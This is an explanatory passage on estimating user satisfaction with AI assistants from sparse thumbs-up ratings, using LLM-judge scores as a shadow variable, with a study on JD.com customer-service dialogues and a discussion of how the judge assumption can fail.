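An operator without an audit can still combine ratings and judge scores if it makes a different assumption. The earlier example of a request that revealed nothing had 80% of users satisfied but only 50% of ratings positive. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the conversations with a thumbs-up, 40% of those with a thumbs-down and 80% of all conversations. If its approval rates are the same for satisfied and dissatisfied users who did not rate, the satisfied share s must fulfil

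0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.8

The solution is 80%, which is correct. The judge's verdict serves as a shadow variable here, as automatic tests could for a coding assistant.

Chen and colleagues extend this idea to judges too crude to determine a single answer, and compute the range of averages that fit both the ratings and the judge's scores. They tested it on 3,300 dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com that annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models acting as customers decided which ratings to hide. On average, the range was 0.23 points wide with the judge's scores and 2.05 without them. The midpoint of the range was off by 0.06 points on average, less than the error of the Heckman correction and the other methods they compared. However, the Heckman model had no instrument, so the comparison did not test the correction at its best.

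The width of 2.05 also means that about half of the ratings were visible, a far larger share than most AI assistants receive. The simulated customers may differ from real ones in how they decide whether to leave a rating.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot test the assumption about the judge. They provide a sensitivity analysis for violations of that assumption and recommend asking factual questions, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. Prompts that described the customer's personality sometimes predicted the rating better, but they were also more likely to pick up traits that affect who responds.

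Don-Yehiya and colleagues' findings suggest another way for the assumption to fail. Some dissatisfied users may have encountered errors that the judge cannot detect, and they may be less likely to leave a rating than users who encountered obvious errors. If the judge approved 60% of the conversations of dissatisfied users who did not rate, rather than the assumed 40%, the same calculation would estimate the satisfied share at 88% when it is actually 80%.
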